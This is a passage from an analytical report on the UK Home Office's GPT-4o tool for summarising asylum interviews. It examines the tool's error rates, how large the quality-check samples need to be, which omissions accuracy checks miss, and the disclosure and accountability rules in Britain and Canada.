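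Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the Home Office warned that all its methods relied on self-reporting. This matters most for its finding that none of the 11 people interviewed felt the summaries had influenced their decisions, because people in the shopping experiment often failed to notice how much a summary had influenced them. The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards.

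### The rollout and the dispute

The summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the minister then responsible. Most public information about its performance comes from the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation that worked with two members of parliament to obtain ministers' answers and official documents. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, the group reports that both asylum tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries between April and July and found more errors than in the pilot.

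EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* adds, from the group's full report, that the specialists checked 203 summaries and 22% failed. They then gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures in the first review, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. A summary gets a second review if it fails the first or if somebody flags it. The Open Rights Group gives the failure rate for the second review as 15%, which is 30 of the original 203 summaries.

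Both are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists probably applied a different standard. In the pilot they removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, and after the rollout they used a scoring form, so the figures don't establish that the tool got worse. More importantly, specialists no longer read every summary before a caseworker does. In the pilot, caseworkers received none of the summaries the specialists judged faulty. If the sample is representative, roughly one in five of the summaries they now receive would fail the first review.

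The 0.3% is a rough estimate. It divides 203 by 70,000, which is about the number of asylum cases the Home Office handles in an average four months. Nobody outside the department knows how many summaries the tool produced, and the tool went live so late in April that the period was closer to three months than four. The true share could be well above 0.3%, though it is probably still small.

Ministers have mainly replied that the summary is only an aid. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. The Home Office later said that staff use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also promised to publish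 updated evaluations, but it has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Audits of changing tools do go out of date quickly, but the department is already using these tools to help decide real claims.

Illingworth points to a tension in the official position. The 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts faster, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. The argument is good but not conclusive, because caseworkers in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what a claim was about, and someone who knows the outline may get through 50 pages faster without skipping any. A record of which transcript pages caseworkers open, and for how long, would help settle the question.

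The Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time overall. By its analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries. The number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, so there were also fewer cases to decide.

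### What 203 checks can show

A sample of 0.3% sounds useless, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many summaries the office checks, not on what share of the total they represent. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 95% range for the failure rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.222 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.222 \times 0.778}{203}} \approx 0.222 \pm 0.057,$$

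or roughly 17% to 28%. (This formula failed for the five-run samples in the hospital audit, but it works well enough with 203.) The range would be almost the same whether the tool had produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000. For every 10,000 summaries, between about 1,700 and 2,800 would fail. Checking more of them would narrow the range, but the department already has enough evidence to know that failures are common.

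The 19 unexplained summaries add more uncertainty, since the rate would be 32% if they all failed. It is also unclear how the specialists chose their sample. The true rate is lower if they favoured summaries that had drawn complaints, and higher if they favoured simple cases.

Small samples are a bigger problem for finding rare faults. If a share $f$ of summaries has a certain fault, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is

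$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

For a fault in 5% of summaries, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. Rarer faults take many more:

| Share of summaries with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding one such summary proves that the fault exists but gives a poor idea of how common it is. The table's figures also hold only if checkers recognise every fault they see. In the experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught at most about a third of the omissions planted in draft messages. At that rate, 59 checks would have only a 63% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of summaries, and the office would need 179 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

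An overall failure rate can also hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose 5% of claimants speak a language the model handles badly. A random sample of 203 summaries would include about ten of theirs, and even if all ten passed, the group's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. In the pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test every characteristic. An office should draw a separate sample for each group it has reason to worry about.

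Checking a sample of summaries takes a modest share of the time they save. If a proper check takes 90 minutes, most of it spent reading the transcript, checking 300 of every 10,000 summaries would take 450 hours. If each summary saves 23 minutes, the 10,000 save about 3,800 hours, so the checks would use about 12% of the saving. Checking all of them, as the specialists did in the pilot, would take 15,000 hours, nearly four times the hours saved.

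### Why a check for accuracy can miss demotion

According to EIN, the Open Rights Group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear. Illingworth quotes a Home Office reply from September that explains it. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, including factual consistency and relevance (whether it left out the most important facts from the interview). A summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score its factual consistency at 2 or below, but a low relevance score alone cannot make it fail.

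A checker who notices an obvious gap may well judge the summary not useful, so the 45 failures could include some serious omissions. But a summary can also give a caseworker a good idea of what the claim is about and contain no errors, yet omit the fact that should decide the claim.

In an invented interview, a claimant says on page 6 that they belonged to an opposition party and on page 14 that the police held them for two days, "I think in March". On page 41, when asked about family, they mention that the police came to their sister's house last month looking for them. The summary describes the claimant's party membership and their detention in March.

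| What the caseworker needs to know | In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why the claimant is at risk | Party membership (page 6) | Present |
| What has happened to them | Two days' detention (page 14) | Present |
| How sure they are of the date | "I think in March" (page 14) | Firmer: "in March" |
| What has happened since they left | Police visited their sister (page 41) | Absent |

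The claim depends on what would happen if the claimant returned, and the visit is the best evidence that the police are still looking for them. The summary's firmer date could also hurt the claimant. If they later say the detention was in April, a caseworker who remembers the summary may see a contradiction, even though the transcript shows only that the claimant was unsure of the date.

A standard reference list suits casework better than ministerial briefing, because the same questions come up in every claim. The department could write the questions in the left-hand column once. For each claim, a checker would fill in the answers in the second column from the transcript before opening the summary. The summary would fail if it lacked an answer that could change the decision.

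The office also needs to know how many omissions its checkers miss. It can delete an important fact from each of 20 summaries, mix these altered copies with the real summaries the checkers receive, and count how many of the omissions they catch. It must keep the altered copies out of the real case files. If the checkers catch half of the planted omissions and find serious omissions in 10% of the real summaries, the true rate is probably nearer 20%, assuming they raise no false alarms.

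The Home Office's other safeguards are unlikely to fill the gap. Its regular quality reviews cover interviews and decisions, and Tuckett notes that the department has cut its target for sampling decisions from 3.5% to 2%. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, but only if they notice the fault. The inbox received seven reports in four months.

Sampling one tool's output also misses what staff produce with other tools. The inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with this. In the inspectors' 2025 survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones.

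### Links to the source, and records of how the summary came about

The easiest way to help readers is to link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from. Caseworkers in the pilot wanted this, and it would probably save them time. Linking makes the software more complicated, and someone has to test whether the links lead to the right passages.

Like citations in general, these links help readers find errors more than omissions. But software can also use them to show what was left out, by shading every part of the transcript that no sentence in the summary links to. In the invented interview, page 41 would be shaded, as would most other pages, because a summary leaves out nearly everything. A caseworker could still skim the shaded passages for anything on the reference list.

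The office should also keep the prompt, the name and version of the model, the source, the summary as the model wrote it, and any edits. Otherwise, if someone challenges a decision a year later, nobody will be able to tell what the caseworker read. Running the model again may not reproduce the summary, because the wording varies between runs and the model may no longer exist. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it would retire GPT-4 in January. If the Home Office moves the tool to another model, the 203 checks will no longer describe the tool in use, and the sampling will have to start again.

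Storing the records costs little, but they contain accounts of persecution, so the office has to restrict access to them and delete them on a fixed schedule. Prompts carry less risk because they needn't contain personal details. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office has nevertheless refused to release the prompt for its summaries. Canada's innovation ministry has not disclosed the prompts for its consultation either. An office that fears people would tailor their evidence to a published prompt could still show the prompt to an inspector.

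These checks work only if the office knows which documents a model helped to write. Thomas found that the defence ministry keeps no central record, so it would have no list to sample from.

### Telling people and letting them correct the summary

Every reader should know that a model wrote the summary and whether anyone has checked it, and one line at the top is enough to tell them. Whether to tell the person the summary describes is more contentious. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. Anna Turley, who took over as minister, confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants about its use of AI.

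Claimants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary. Johari (2026) objects that the tool gives the decision-maker a reconstruction of a claimant's account without showing where it differs from the original.

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers argue that fairness gives asylum claimants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the AI-written summaries. They think the case for disclosure is strongest for interview summaries, because claimants are well placed to correct them. They also warn that a caseworker who relies on a summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, as the Australian minister did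 in the land claim case.

The opinion is advice to a campaign group, and no court has endorsed it. If caseworkers do read every transcript, the argument about overlooked evidence is much weaker. The argument for disclosure is less affected, because a summary can influence even someone who has read the source.

The claimant is probably the best person available to find omissions. They know what they said and which parts mattered most to them, and they would notice at once that the visit to their sister was missing. Having claimants check summaries mainly requires interpreters and time. If a caseworker spent more than 23 minutes per claim dealing with corrections, the tool would save no time. Sending the summary with the interview record would limit the time needed, because the claimant could comment on both at once.

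Claimants also have an interest in how the summary reads, and some will ask for changes that the transcript doesn't support. The office can attach their comments to the summary instead of rewriting it. The caseworker can then compare any disputed point with the transcript.

### Who answers for the emphasis, and who has to read the source

In the asylum system, a caseworker is responsible for each decision, but that doesn't make anyone responsible for what thousands of summaries tend to leave out. Tuckett reports that inspectors struggled even to establish who was accountable for the quality of decisions. An office needs one named person who is responsible for the prompt and the reference list and has authority to suspend the tool. Someone else should run the checks, because the person in charge of the tool may be tempted to define failure leniently.

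Institutions should agree on the threshold for suspending a tool before the results arrive. Suppose the rule is to suspend the tool if the whole 95% range for the failure rate is above 15%. The 45 failures in the Home Office's first review give a range of 17% to 28%, so the office would suspend the tool. The 30 failures in the second review give a range of about 10% to 20%, so the office would keep using it. The office therefore has to decide in advance which review counts.

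The Home Office requires caseworkers to read the whole source every time, which is the strictest possible rule on reading it. The rule is appropriate when a mistake could send someone back to persecution, but it is hard to enforce. Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers don't have to verify a summary against the transcript, so someone could read both and never compare them. Caseworkers also work under pressure. In the inspectors' survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality.

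Time targets can undermine the rule even while it remains in force. If managers start to expect a review in 49 minutes because the pilot achieved it, a caseworker who needs 72 minutes to read the transcript properly will fall behind. An office that requires full reading has to base its targets on how long full reading takes.

It could also specify that caseworkers read the transcript first and use the summary afterwards as a reminder while writing the decision, as the shopping experiment suggests. They would lose some of the time saved by knowing the outline in advance, but the summary would be less likely to determine what they look for.

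For less serious decisions, a narrower rule may protect more if staff would follow it but ignore a broad one. For example, the rule might require staff to read the source before any decision that goes against the person concerned, and whenever the summary reports a contradiction or has no answer to a question on the reference list.

### What the rules require in Britain and Canada

Britain's main guidance is the AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in February 2025. Its principles include using AI lawfully and responsibly, keeping meaningful human control, and being open about its use. Departments must also use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to list, in an online register, tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Each entry explains what the tool does, how it fits into the decision, who is responsible for it, and how people can appeal.

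Neither asylum tool is on the register. Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, about visitor visas. Other public bodies, including the schools inspectorate and the courts service, have listed the tools they use for summarising. The Home Office says it began developing the asylum tools before the standard became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. Alsherif and Deen report that when asked about the Playbook, the department confirmed it had not followed the principles and referred to the pilots. The pilots came before the Playbook, but the department introduced the summaries nationally 14 months after the Playbook was published.

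The problem is wider than asylum. Bot Mutiny reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, has found 11 high-risk AI systems in use across government that are missing from the register.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further by covering systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so it would probably apply to an interview summary. Before launching such a system, a federal department must assess its likely impact and publish the assessment. For all but the lowest-impact systems, it must also tell the people affected that it uses automation. They are entitled to an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. The directive concerns decisions about individual clients, so it would not have required the innovation ministry to publish its consultation prompts.

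The British register informs the public that a tool exists, while the Canadian directive also requires notice to the people whose cases the tool affects. Neither specifically requires a department to show those people the summary or to measure what its summaries omit. British data protection law lets people request the personal data a department holds about them, but few claimants will request a summary they don't know exists.

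Outside scrutiny may increase. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, and that the data regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. An inspector could start by asking for the relevance scores from the 203 checks. If the specialists filled in the whole form, these scores already give the Home Office some evidence of how often its summaries leave out the most important facts.
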